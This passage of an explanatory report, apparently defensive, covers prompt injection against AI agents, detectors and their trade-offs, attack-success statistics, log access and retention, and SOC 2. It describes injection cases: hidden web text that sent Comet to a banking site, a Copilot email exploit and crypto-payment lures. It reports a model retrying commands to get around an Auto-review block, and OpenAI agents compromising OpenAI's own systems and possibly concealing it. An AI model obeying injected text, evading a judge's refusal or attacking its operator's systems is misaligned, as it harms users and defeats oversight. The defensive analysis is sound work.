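Ranking finished runs for review does little against prompt injection, because the harmful email may already have gone out by then. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 defines prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in a tool result that an agent processes during a task. The attack succeeds if the model follows the instruction as though the user had given it. For example, a customer could hide such an instruction in a letter uploaded to their own record, and the email agent would read it while looking up a late order.

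One web page or shared document containing injected instructions can affect every agent that processes it, so an attacker doesn't need to know which agent will read it. Srikumar and Nguyen describe two cases from 2025, both in products that had gone through safety testing. Text hidden in a web page directed Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to the user's banking site to extract their login details. A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot let an attacker email the agent instructions to pass on the user's sensitive files, and the user didn't have to click on anything.

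*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler has found websites with hidden text meant to get agents to make cryptocurrency payments. So people are trying such attacks on the open web, though this doesn't show that any agent paid.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programs query in a language called SQL. The attacker types SQL into a web form, perhaps in the surname box, and a poorly written program pastes it into a query, so the database runs the attacker's text as a command. The standard fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the command with a blank for the surname. The database treats whatever fills the blank as a value, never as part of the command.

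The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against expecting a similar fix for language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, the centre's technical director for platforms research, argues that a model has no equivalent of the blank. The harness may send the employee's request and the customer's letter as separate items, but the model receives them as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token.

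Developers can train a model to prioritise the user's instructions. They can also mark outside text as data, as Microsoft does with spotlighting (PYMNTS, *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*). These methods make an attack less likely to work, but they don't guarantee that the model will ignore injected instructions. David C thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never have a fix as thorough as parameterised queries were for SQL injection. OpenAI made a similar admission the same month, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

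David C prefers to think of the model as a "confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. The email agent can read any customer's record, so an outsider without that access tries to get the agent to read one. Developers can usually fix this flaw in an ordinary program, but David C argues that they can't fix it in the same way in a language model, so a company should limit the damage a confused model could do. If the remaining risk is too high, the job may not suit a language model.

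Detection is also difficult because whether a sentence is an attack depends on what the user wanted. Suppose a customer writes, "Please send a copy of this to our accountant at the address below." The agent should send the copy if E-17 asked it to deal with the customer's requests. But if E-17 asked only for a summary, sending anything would mean taking instructions from the wrong person. A detector that reads only the customer's email cannot distinguish these cases, because the email is the same in both.

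### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | What it sees | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier on incoming text | The tool result | Before the model acts on the text |
| Second model as judge | The text or the proposed action, usually with some context | Before or after the action |
| Check against the task | The user's request and the proposed tool call | Before the harness runs the call |
| Source tracking | Where each value in the tool call came from | Before the harness runs the call |

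A classifier scans incoming text for passages that resemble injected instructions. Anthropic runs such classifiers, which it calls probes, in many of its products. The simplest version is a list of forbidden phrases, but David C warns that there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Blocking text can also remove information the agent needs. PromptGuard, a published classifier, discards any email or document it flags. In one test with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, an agent protected by PromptGuard finished 16.19% of users' tasks while under attack, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026). Without any attack or defence, the same model finished 61.86%.

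A second model can take more of the context into account. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Auto-review, a Codex feature in which a second model judges certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. It blocks any command it considers unsafe and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In tests that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the decision in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by retrying a similar command, while GPT-6 Astra never did. A judge's verdicts can also vary with the setting, as the wide range of false-positive rates for AlignmentCheck showed, and a judge that reads the attacker's text may be manipulated by it.

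Checking a proposed action against the user's task avoids some of this. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) proposes having software draw up a plan from the user's objective and the list of available tools before the agent reads any outside material, so an attacker's text cannot influence the plan. Ordinary code then compares each tool call with the plan, and a reasoning model examines only the calls that depart from it.

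For the late order, the plan might allow one query for C-44's record and one email to C-44. The check would flag an email to any other address, regardless of why the agent wrote it. The method is less useful for a request such as "do whatever the customer asks", because the plan would have to allow almost anything. The check would also pass an email to C-44 whose wording the attacker had influenced.

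Some rules can only be enforced by checking more than one call. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), *Progent* checks the tool and its arguments, whereas VIGIL also checks the order of events and how values move between calls. A rule against emailing outsiders after reading an account number needs the kind of check VIGIL does.

Source tracking labels each piece of data with its source. In CaMeL, the best-known research design, the steps of the task come from the user's trusted request, and outside text can supply values for those steps but cannot add new ones. If the customer's letter contains an email address, the harness could let the agent quote the address but not send email to it. Microsoft's FIDES also tracks the flow of information and uses fixed rules to block forbidden flows. Neither system depends on recognising an attack, so rewording the letter doesn't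 help the attacker. But the deployer has to build the harness around the labels, and an agent that must take its next step from an outside document will often need an exception to the rules.

All four detectors can miss what happens inside a tool. An agent might ask to run a project's tests, which looks harmless, but the test program might then delete a system file. *AgentBouncer* (2026) describes a defence for coding agents that watches system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open or delete a file. When a system call looks suspicious, a language model judges whether it fits the tool call. AgentBouncer wrongly denied at least one system call in 3.42% of harmless tool calls, but only about 0.25% failed as a result, because the tools could usually carry on without the denied request.

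### Before the action or after it

A check can prevent harm only if the harness waits for its result before running the tool call. A later check may come after some harm has occurred. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) measured how much data can escape before such a check, using AEGIS, a system for agents on supercomputers that checks a report of each agent's activity once a second. This is not the Aegis that Nian and colleagues describe, which checks each call before it runs.

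The supercomputer system detected each of the four kinds of attack in all three trials. The median delay was about 500 milliseconds, because the attacks began halfway between two checks. By then the agents had sent out a median of 50 to 519 bytes, depending on the attack. Fifty bytes is enough for a password or an account number. More frequent checks would reduce the amount of data sent out but not eliminate it.

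Late detection is still useful when harm builds up over time. If an injection makes the email agent write to 300 customers, an alarm after the second email prevents most of the damage. David C also points out attackers will probably have to refine their attempts, so a series of failed tool calls may be an early warning. The harness therefore needs to log the calls it blocks as well as those it runs.

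### Speed and computing cost

Speed is no longer a serious obstacle for checks that use fixed rules. Aegis scans all the text in a tool call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the deployer's policies, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which would total less than a fifth of a second over 20 calls, and the delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Held calls must wait for a reviewer, so if a deployer holds many calls, human review will cause far more delay than the software.

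A fast check may not catch much. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a filter that compares a tool call's arguments with known patterns in an average of 7.5 microseconds. On its own, the filter caught roughly 13 of 50 adversarial prompts, so the design passes the remaining calls to a slower check based on a language model. *AgentTrust* (2026) similarly uses 170 rules for clear cases and a model for ambiguous ones.

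Running a model on all traffic takes more compute, though Anthropic's two-stage classifiers cut that overhead from 23% to about 1%. As an illustration, suppose a light check adds 0.5% and flags 2% of traffic (both figures are invented) for a full analysis that adds 23%. The total is 0.5% + 2% × 23%, or about 1%. However, the full analysis never runs on attacks that the light check misses.

Those classifiers look for violations of Anthropic's policies rather than for prompt injection, so 1% is only a rough guide to the overhead of an injection detector. Broader monitoring can take a lot of computing power. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra's customers for signs that the model is misbehaving, and calls the computing overhead "significant".

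### Known attacks

The PromptGuard example shows that blocking attacks is easy if the agent is allowed to fail at its job, so a detector's results need to cover harmless work as well as attacks. Nian and colleagues report both for Aegis, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues. Aegis blocked all 48 chosen attacks before any had an effect, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls.

Forty-eight attacks are too few to show that Aegis rarely misses one. Even with a true miss rate of 6% on attacks like these, it would have about a 5% chance (0.94⁴⁸) of catching all 48. The attacks also covered seven categories of risk, so only some of them were prompt injections, and none adapted to Aegis.

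The false-positive rate of 1.2% is also uncertain. It is based on only six flagged calls, so the true rate could be roughly 0.4% to 2.6%. The harmless calls were routine operations such as database queries and file reads, and a company's own work may include more unusual ones. At 1.2%, the company with a million calls a day would get about 12,000 false alarms a day.

*Parallax* (2026) shows that making a detector stricter can block more attacks but also more legitimate actions. With its default settings, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate actions. The three attacks it missed were ambiguous actions, such as sending data to an address that looked like a genuine validation service. The strictest settings blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate actions. For most companies, stopping three more attacks would not justify blocking that much of the agent's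 ordinary work.

Other systems have had similar results on known attacks. Agent-Sentry compares an agent's actions with patterns from past runs, applies fixed rules to sensitive values and sends unclear cases to a language model. It stopped 94.3% of successful injections in two public benchmarks and let 95.1% of harmless runs through, according to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). AgentTrust was correct in 95.0% of 300 scenarios that its developers wrote. A deployer can reasonably expect to stop most known attacks while interrupting perhaps a few percent of harmless runs.

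### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence succeed much more often than fixed test sets suggest. Their success rate also rises with the number of attempts they get, often called the attack budget. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from an older benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models by attacking them. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance, the rate with 100 attempts would be about 99%. The lower observed rate suggests that some scenarios resist almost every attack while others fail after a few attempts.

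Results from 2026 are much better. The table shows them for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking and for GPT-6 Astra. The scenario figures include any scenario in which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Model and test | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, 1,130 Gray Swan attacks | 15 | 2.0% | – |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 | 13 of 40 scenarios; 0.56% of attempts | 4 of 40; 0.18% |
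| Opus 5, controlling a computer screen | 200 | 1 of 14; 0.54% | 1 of 14; 0.25% |
| Opus 5, browsing | 10 | 11 of 129; 3.70% | 0 of 129 |
| Astra, 1,810 Gray Swan attacks | 15 | – | 8.5% |

Without safeguards, only about 45 of 8,000 attempts in the coding tests succeeded, but 13 of the 40 scenarios had at least one success. The share of successful attempts is the more useful measure for a company that expects a single careless attack, while the share of scenarios with a success is more useful if it expects a persistent attacker.

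The two Gray Swan results are not comparable because the tests used different sets of attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 20.0% in Anthropic's test and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic also selected the attacks for its own comparison, though it chose ones that worked well across many models.

The other tests in the table use attackers that adapt, but not always to the model being tested. In the coding test, the attacking software was trained against earlier models, so software trained against Opus 5 might do better. The tests are harsher than real life in other respects. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with each attempt.

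VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, controlled a computer screen, attackers broke it within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Those percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios. If the tests were similar, Opus 5 reduced the number of scenarios broken to one within six months.

Opus 5's result in the table, no breaches in 129 scenarios, is impressive, but it holds only with auto mode, which combines Anthropic's probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The Decoder's headline suggests that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in browsers, but the result is also compatible with a true breach rate of about 2% in similar scenarios. A deployer that connects Opus 5 to its own harness may not have the same protection as users of Anthropic's products.

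How much a safeguard helps also depends on the task and the safeguard's design. Probes reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 4.8 from 7.03% to 2.09% in coding, but only from 7.14% to 5.11% in controlling a screen. In Anthropic's earlier browser tests, its old safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced it to 1.4%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for results on the kind of work the agent will do, rather than ask whether the vendor uses a classifier.

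TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, its automated attacker, GPT-Red, succeeded in 3.77% of indirect attacks (those whose instructions come from outside content) on GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for Astra was 0.21%. But OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the model may have learned to resist this attacker better than others. The 8.5% rate for Gray Swan's attacks is probably a better guide, though it also reflects 15 attempts rather than one.

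A vendor's claim to have tested an agent against thousands of attacks may be weaker evidence of security than it seems. A team from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained two versions of the same small model, each on attacks from a different automated tool. The version trained on 7,132 attacks was fooled in as many as 19 of 40 test tasks, compared with 11 for the version trained on 4,282. The researchers think the larger collection mostly repeated a few techniques in different words.

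The team's own training method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After this training, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that kept rewriting their text for about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks, which the researchers chose because they were known weak spots. These were small models, so the figures are weak evidence about Opus 5 or Astra, but the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks is similar.

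### Limiting the harm

Because some attacks will get through, David C recommends concentrating on safeguards that don't depend on a language model. One rule is that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After the email agent reads a customer's letter, it could still reply to that customer but no longer open other customers' records, because the customer has no right to see them.

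*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) proposes a gateway between the agent and its tools that could enforce such rules. The gateway checks the arguments of each call as well as the name of the tool, so an agent that is allowed to send email can still be restricted in what it sends and to whom. It also labels tool results as untrusted and limits how often an agent can use each tool. With a limit of five emails an hour, an injection that would otherwise have reached 300 customers overnight would reach far fewer.

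The gateway can also offer a "propose" version of each tool that takes an action. The email agent would save a draft, and E-09 would read the draft before sending it. OpenAI instead uses a confirmation policy, a set of instructions for when the model should ask the user for approval. In deliberately difficult workplace tests, the policy reduced the share of runs with harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 3.4% to 3.0% for Astra. An injected model might ignore these instructions, but it cannot send an email if the harness gives it only a tool for saving drafts.

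A tool's description can carry an injection because the agent reads it. The gateway stores a hash of each description when the company approves the tool, so it can detect later changes. The hash does not help if the description was malicious from the start, so someone at the company has to read it before approving the tool. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* covers a study of more than 540,000 open-source components by Ox Security, which sells security software. Ox found injected instructions or similar tampering in 22% of the MCP servers it flagged as suspicious, and 82% were malicious in the first version it saw.

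Srikumar and Nguyen argue that restrictions work only against failures someone has predicted, in reply to some security specialists who conclude that companies should restrict agents rather than monitor them. A company can list the email agent's permitted recipients and records in advance, and fixed rules can enforce that list with little overhead, but the company cannot list every acceptable sentence. An injection that makes the agent promise C-44 a refund would break none of those rules, so the company would still need a detector or a reviewer to catch it.

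## Who may read the logs and how long they are kept

A reviewer can catch a refund promised by email only if they are allowed to read the email. People use "tiered access" for two different limits on who can read an agent's records. The first is on what a company can see of its own agents, which depends on its plan with a vendor and each employee's role. The second is on what outsiders such as researchers and regulators can see, which depends on what a company agrees or is obliged to show them and ranges from a page of statistics to the model itself.

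### What a customer's plan includes

Most products keep events separate from content, which is the text of the prompts, responses and tool results. An event record might show that E-17 started a session at 10:02 and that the agent opened a file. An investigator who has only the events can often tell who was involved, but not whether an email disclosed something it should not have.

The audit log for Copilot, Microsoft's family of AI assistants, records which user and agent took part in each event, when, and in which application. It also lists the files and emails that Copilot opened, with their sensitivity labels, and flags any prompt injection that Microsoft detected in them. The log contains only identification numbers for the prompts and responses, so an investigator could learn that Copilot had read an email containing an injection but would have to look elsewhere for what Copilot wrote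 next.

According to Microsoft's *Apply retention policies to Copilot prompts and responses*, Copilot Chat stores prompts and responses in a hidden folder in the user's mailbox, and the user's company can set a policy to keep or delete them. Administrators have to select Copilot when they create the policy, because older policies don't cover it. Microsoft directs staff who need the text to eDiscovery tools, which companies use to gather evidence for legal cases. *Microsoft Launches the Copilot Interaction Export API*, by Office 365 for IT Pros (2025), describes an interface that also lets programs retrieve the text.

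Anthropic makes a similar division in its Compliance API, an interface through which a customer's software can collect records. *Access the Compliance API* lists it as available to organisations on the Enterprise plan and to customers of the developer platform, but the two groups don't get the same records. According to the *Compliance API FAQ*, an administrator on the developer platform can create a key for the Activity Feed, which covers who did what and when but contains no prompts or responses. Only an owner of an Enterprise organisation can create the key needed to read those. A compliance officer with that key can retrieve chats, files and transcripts of sessions in applications such as Claude Code, including tool calls and their results. The transcripts omit the chain of thought, and they include only the first 10,000 bytes of each tool input or result unless the officer asks for more.

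These transcripts come from Anthropic's own applications. If a company builds its email agent on the Claude API, the Compliance API provides none of the agent's prompts or responses, so the company has to record them itself. The same is true of Claude Code when an employee uses it with a developer key or through another company's cloud. Where transcripts of sessions on an employee's computer are available, they show what Claude received and returned, not what happened on the computer.

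| Product | Events | Text of prompts and responses |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Standard audit log, 180 days by default | Separate search and export tools; the customer sets the retention policy |
| Claude Enterprise | Activity Feed, six years | Compliance API, with a key from an owner; chats stay indefinitely by default |
| Agent built on the Claude API | Administrative and resource events, six years | None through the Compliance API |
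| ChatGPT Enterprise | Compliance API, for workspace owners | Same interface |

OpenAI gives workspace owners on ChatGPT Enterprise time-stamped conversations, uploaded files and the assistant's saved memories.

A customer's rights also depend on who hosts the model. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes two ways to use Claude on Google Cloud. Anthropic's retention terms apply when Anthropic manages the service, but the customer has to consult Google's terms when Google manages the service and processes the data. Two companies running the same agent on the same model and cloud could therefore have different records a month later.

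Employees without access to the company's logs can affect what an investigator finds. If E-17 deletes a chat in Claude, the Compliance API still returns a record of the chat and the time it was deleted, but not its text. Anthropic advises customers to export anything they need to keep while it is still available. An administrator of a separate developer organisation can switch the Compliance API off, which stops most recording until someone switches it back on. The Activity Feed records that change, so an auditor who finds a week with no activity should first look for an entry showing that the API was switched off.

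### How long the default lasts

The default retention period often determines whether an investigation is possible. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for its API, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days unless the law or a safety concern requires longer. Microsoft keeps Copilot's audit entries for 180 days. If a deployer discovered a problem after eight weeks, as OpenAI did with the Medicare portal, the entries from when it began would already be gone under 30-day retention but still searchable under 180-day retention.

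Individual subscribers may have different terms from companies. Under a September 2025 version of Anthropic's *Data policies*, the company kept consumers' Claude Code data for five years if they let it use the data to improve its models, and for 30 days if they didn't.

Microsoft's 180-day retention period dates from a dispute in 2023 over whether vendors should charge for security logs. That July, Microsoft disclosed that intruders it linked to China had read email at about 25 organisations, including US government agencies. The State Department noticed the intrusion because it paid for a premium plan, whose logs showed when someone had opened individual emails. Customers on cheaper plans didn't have those logs. After criticism from US officials, Microsoft agreed to give standard customers more of its security logs at no extra cost.

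Microsoft also extended the default retention period for standard audit logs from 90 to 180 days, starting with logs from 17 October 2023, as Ilango (2025) explains in *How long the copilot interactions are stored without a retention policy*. Keeping logs for longer than 180 days requires the premium audit service.

Vendors have a reasonable case for charging for detailed logs, since storage costs money and such logs are of little use to a customer with nobody to read them. But a customer who can't see an intrusion can't know that the better log was worth buying. And when the weakness is in the vendor's own product, customers have to pay the vendor for evidence of it.

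The same issue now arises with agents. Microsoft includes audit logs for its own Copilots in the standard service but charges per record for activity in other companies' AI applications. A company that also uses other vendors' agents would pay more to log them all, although those may be the agents it knows least about.

### Zero data retention

Some customers want the provider to keep as little as possible. Under zero data retention, the provider does not store prompts or responses after returning the result, so there is no stored text for its staff to read or an intruder to steal.

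The arrangement also removes a second copy of the evidence, which could have replaced a lost harness log or revealed gaps in it.

Agents fit this arrangement poorly because many of their features need to store information between steps. OpenAI excludes its interfaces for agents and for stored conversations from zero retention. Anthropic excludes most uses of Claude Managed Agents, which keeps session transcripts until the customer deletes them, and the tool that lets Claude run code, which may retain data for up to 30 days. Anthropic warns customers not to rely on its API to block ineligible features. A developer could add code execution to the email agent and start storing customers' data at Anthropic without seeing an error message.

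Zero retention has exceptions even for eligible features. Anthropic may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag them. OpenAI keeps images that it suspects show child sexual abuse. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models, after written notice. In some cases OpenAI then keeps encrypted logs that its staff read only if the law requires it. In others, its staff may read content that its classifiers have flagged, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks.

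In June 2026, Anthropic stopped offering ordinary zero retention for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* requires data to be stored for 30 days because some misuse is visible only across many requests. An attacker might send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A classifier that checks each request separately and then discards it cannot detect this pattern.

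By default, Anthropic's staff cannot read this stored data, but a small group of approved reviewers may do so when, for example, an automated system flags a conversation. Anthropic records every access in a log it calls "tamper-proof". Outsiders cannot verify this claim themselves, as with other logs that their owner controls, although eligible customers can get their own access logs.

Many regulated companies still found the rule hard to accept. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that they may have to notify all their customers and change contracts if they add another company that stores sensitive data. Some must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug safety reports, and their own staff already have the necessary clearance.

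OpenAI took a different approach from Anthropic's 30-day rule, as Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, Private Safety Processing, which works as follows:

1. The customer's prompts and responses go into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI was also developing a version in which it stores them, encrypted with the customer's keys.
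2. Automated software examines related interactions together.
3. If the software detects a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff see only its category and severity.
4. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can share the text if it wants to appeal.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, after consulting more than 100 customers. The system can also keep the data in the customer's cloud account, and it sends flags to the customer's staff for review. The Stack points out that customers must still store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor. "Zero retention" therefore now means only that the provider doesn't keep the data. A record of the run may survive for a while, which could help an investigator. A deployer should check whether its own staff can read that record and how long it is kept.

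Each design has a weakness. OpenAI can act on a category and a severity, so a wrongly flagged customer may have to disclose confidential text to show it did nothing wrong. Because the base rate of misuse is so low, this could happen often. Anthropic's approach works well against an intruder with a stolen password or an agent that exceeds its task, because the customer wants to stop both. It would be much less useful if the people reviewing the flags were the ones misusing the model.

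### How far an outside reviewer can look

Outside reviewers can't get more access by buying a better plan, so they depend on what the company agrees to show them unless a law compels disclosure. The table lists levels of access, roughly from the least a reviewer can check to the most, and compares them with the access METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI.

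| Access | What a reviewer can check | METR and Redwood at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Summary statistics | Whether the company's account is consistent | Could calculate their own |
| Redacted logs | Which events took place, and often in what order | Received full records instead |
| Full transcripts | What the agents read, wrote and did | About 1,300, with raw chains of thought |
| Interviews with staff | How the company produced the records and what they mean | Spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
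| Running the model again | Whether a suspected cause really produces the behaviour | Could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Training data | Where the behaviour came from | No; outside the agreed scope |

The order is not strict. A company could offer interviews without any logs, for example, leaving a reviewer little to check the answers against. Full transcripts also have limits if the company selects them. METR could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request each dataset. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion.

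The original plan was for two days on the premises at the end of July. OpenAI invited the investigators back twice in August, for six days in total, after they questioned how it had assembled the data and noted gaps. On the last visit, it gave them 1,196 transcripts from a search for agents that had used the message board, though they already had some of these. Without the extra visits, METR would have had to describe an attack by about 700 agents from fewer than 300 transcripts.

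METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, including which models took part, what they did and whether they tried to conceal it. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the benchmark had contributed to the behaviour. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a broader pattern, how far the security breach extended and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were effective. OpenAI also set the period covered, 26 June to 13 July, although its agents kept compromising its own systems after that.

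The public saw less than the investigators did because OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report and allowed only thirty raw excerpts from the agents' chains of thought. METR's private report to the company had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. The investigators could state at the top of the published report whether they believed OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree how to describe. They wrote that, apart from those noted in the report, no redactions had been important to their conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

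METR had argued for deeper access in a post on 28 July, the day before it reached the agreement. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the proposal, under which investigators could run every model involved to try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts, interview staff and use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents. For the most thorough investigations, METR suggested removing parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. It acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

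Critics objected that the company under investigation had chosen the dates, limited the questions and kept the right to remove text. Some said the result should not be called independent, because METR's access to the next incident depends on OpenAI's goodwill. They wanted something closer to an air-accident investigation, in which the investigators decide what to examine and publish.

The investigators partly concede this. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting researchers, and that this influenced their judgement during drafting and redaction. They still stand by their conclusions, and argue that OpenAI set a strong precedent by bringing them in while it was still investigating and by sharing more data when they asked.

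The criticism is stronger about the scope of METR's work than about its accuracy. METR had enough material to check its main counts, and it could have signalled an important redaction. But more transcripts from the same week would not have shown whether agents had behaved this way elsewhere, or whether OpenAI's fixes would work. A deployer deciding whether to use OpenAI's agents would probably care more about those questions than about the exact number of agents in the attack.

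### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

A regulator may have access to the logs without being invited. The EU's AI Act sets logging rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used for purposes such as screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. An agent that ranks job applicants would normally be covered, while one that writes about late orders normally would not.

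Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log must cover events that help to identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and events needed to monitor it in use. The Act does not list the fields that the log must contain for most of these systems. A company could therefore omit approvals from its log and argue that it complies, though a regulator might disagree.

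The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input data that led to a match, and who verified the result. The record of who verified the result resembles the approval field in the email log.

Article 19 requires the provider to keep the automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. In the Act, the provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer. Both duties apply only to logs under the company's control, so a deployer whose agent runs on a vendor's platform may have few logs to keep. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change the period.

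The common defaults of 30 and 180 days both fall short of this six-month minimum, because six calendar months last between 181 and 184 days. A company that relied on Microsoft's default for a high-risk use would have to extend it.

Under Article 21, a provider must give a national authority access to these logs if the authority makes a reasoned request, and the authority must keep them confidential. This access is more reliable than METR's because it doesn't depend on goodwill, but it may be more limited. The article covers logs and the documents needed to show that a system complies, which may not include a chain of thought. It also gives no access to outside researchers or to a job applicant who thinks the agent treated them unfairly.

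None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### Privacy and data minimisation

A complete log of the email agent would contain C-44's account number, the customer's letters and everything E-17 typed. Anyone who stole the log would get much of what they could have stolen from the customer database. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and to keep it no longer than they need it for that purpose. Possible use in an investigation is a purpose, but it's hard to see how it could justify keeping every conversation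 forever.

A deployer can reduce the conflict by keeping events longer than text. It might keep the five entries of the email log for a year and delete the drafts after three months unless someone complains. After the deletion, a reader of the event log could still see that E-09 approved draft B but could not read the draft. The right period for the text depends on how long complaints usually take to arrive, so a company should look at its past cases before choosing one.

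Replacing the text with a hash, as Sharif's format does, also lets a company that stores the text separately delete it without breaking the log's hash chain. But a hash gives little protection to short, predictable data. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit account numbers, so an ordinary computer could hash them all within minutes and find the match. Computing the hash with a secret key prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

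Companies can also study how people use agents without staff reading individual conversations. Anthropic's Clio, introduced in 2024, has a model summarise each conversation without identifying details and then groups similar summaries. Analysts see only groups above a minimum size. They might learn that hundreds of conversations were about refunds, but not what C-44 wrote. The minimum size protects people with unusual requests, who would be easy to recognise in a group of one or two.

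The same minimum can hide a serious but rare problem. If an agent emails a customer's file to a stranger in one run out of 50,000, that run may be too rare to appear in any group. A safety signal like OpenAI's could flag the run, since it doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is.

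## How a SOC 2 Type II examination works

A customer who cannot read a vendor's logs can ask for independent evidence of how the vendor protects them. The vendor usually provides a SOC 2 report. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, a family of reports defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

### A description, an assertion and an opinion

Suppose a vendor hosts email agents for other companies and promises that no engineer will read a customer's transcripts without a manager's approval. This promise is a service commitment. To keep it, the vendor uses a control, in this case a tool that opens a transcript only after a manager has approved a request.

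A SOC 2 examination of this vendor would have three steps:

1. The vendor's management writes a description of the system, including its software, staff, data, procedures and controls.
2. Management signs an assertion that the description is accurate and that the controls meet the chosen criteria.
3. An independent accountant gathers evidence and gives an opinion on the description and the controls.

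The AICPA (2022) explained in a letter to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the controls have to achieve the vendor's own "service commitments and system requirements". The accountant therefore judges the vendor partly against its own promises. A vendor that promises customers little about their transcripts has less to prove, though it must still cover subjects such as access and incident response to meet the criteria.

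The examination is an attestation, which means an accountant gives a formal opinion on a statement by a company's management. In a certification, by contrast, a body decides that a company meets a standard and grants it a certificate. Nobody grants SOC 2 status, and the examination has no score or pass mark. Organizations often call it a certification anyway. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) refers to a "SOC 2 Type I certification", and the software company Lamatic.ai uses the same word in *Lamatic.ai Renews SOC 2 Type 2* (2026).

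A vendor whose controls failed badly still gets a SOC 2 report. The accountant describes the failures in the opinion, so a buyer who asks only whether the vendor "has SOC 2" may never learn of them.

### Categories, criteria and points of focus

The AICPA's Trust Services Criteria fall into five categories:

- security: protection of information and systems against unauthorised access and damage
- availability: whether the system is up and usable when the company has promised it will be
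- processing integrity: whether the system processes data completely, accurately, on time and with authorisation
- confidentiality: protection of information that the company has agreed to keep confidential
- privacy: how the company collects, uses, keeps and deletes personal information

Security is the only category included in every report. Management chooses which of the others, if any, to add. Lamatic.ai's latest report covers three categories, while the examination of TrueWatch, which sells monitoring software, covered every category except processing integrity.

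The security category has 33 criteria, numbered from CC1.1 to CC9.2. Seventeen come from COSO's internal control framework, which US companies also use for financial reporting, and deal with matters such as the independence of the board. The other 16 are closer to security in the usual sense.

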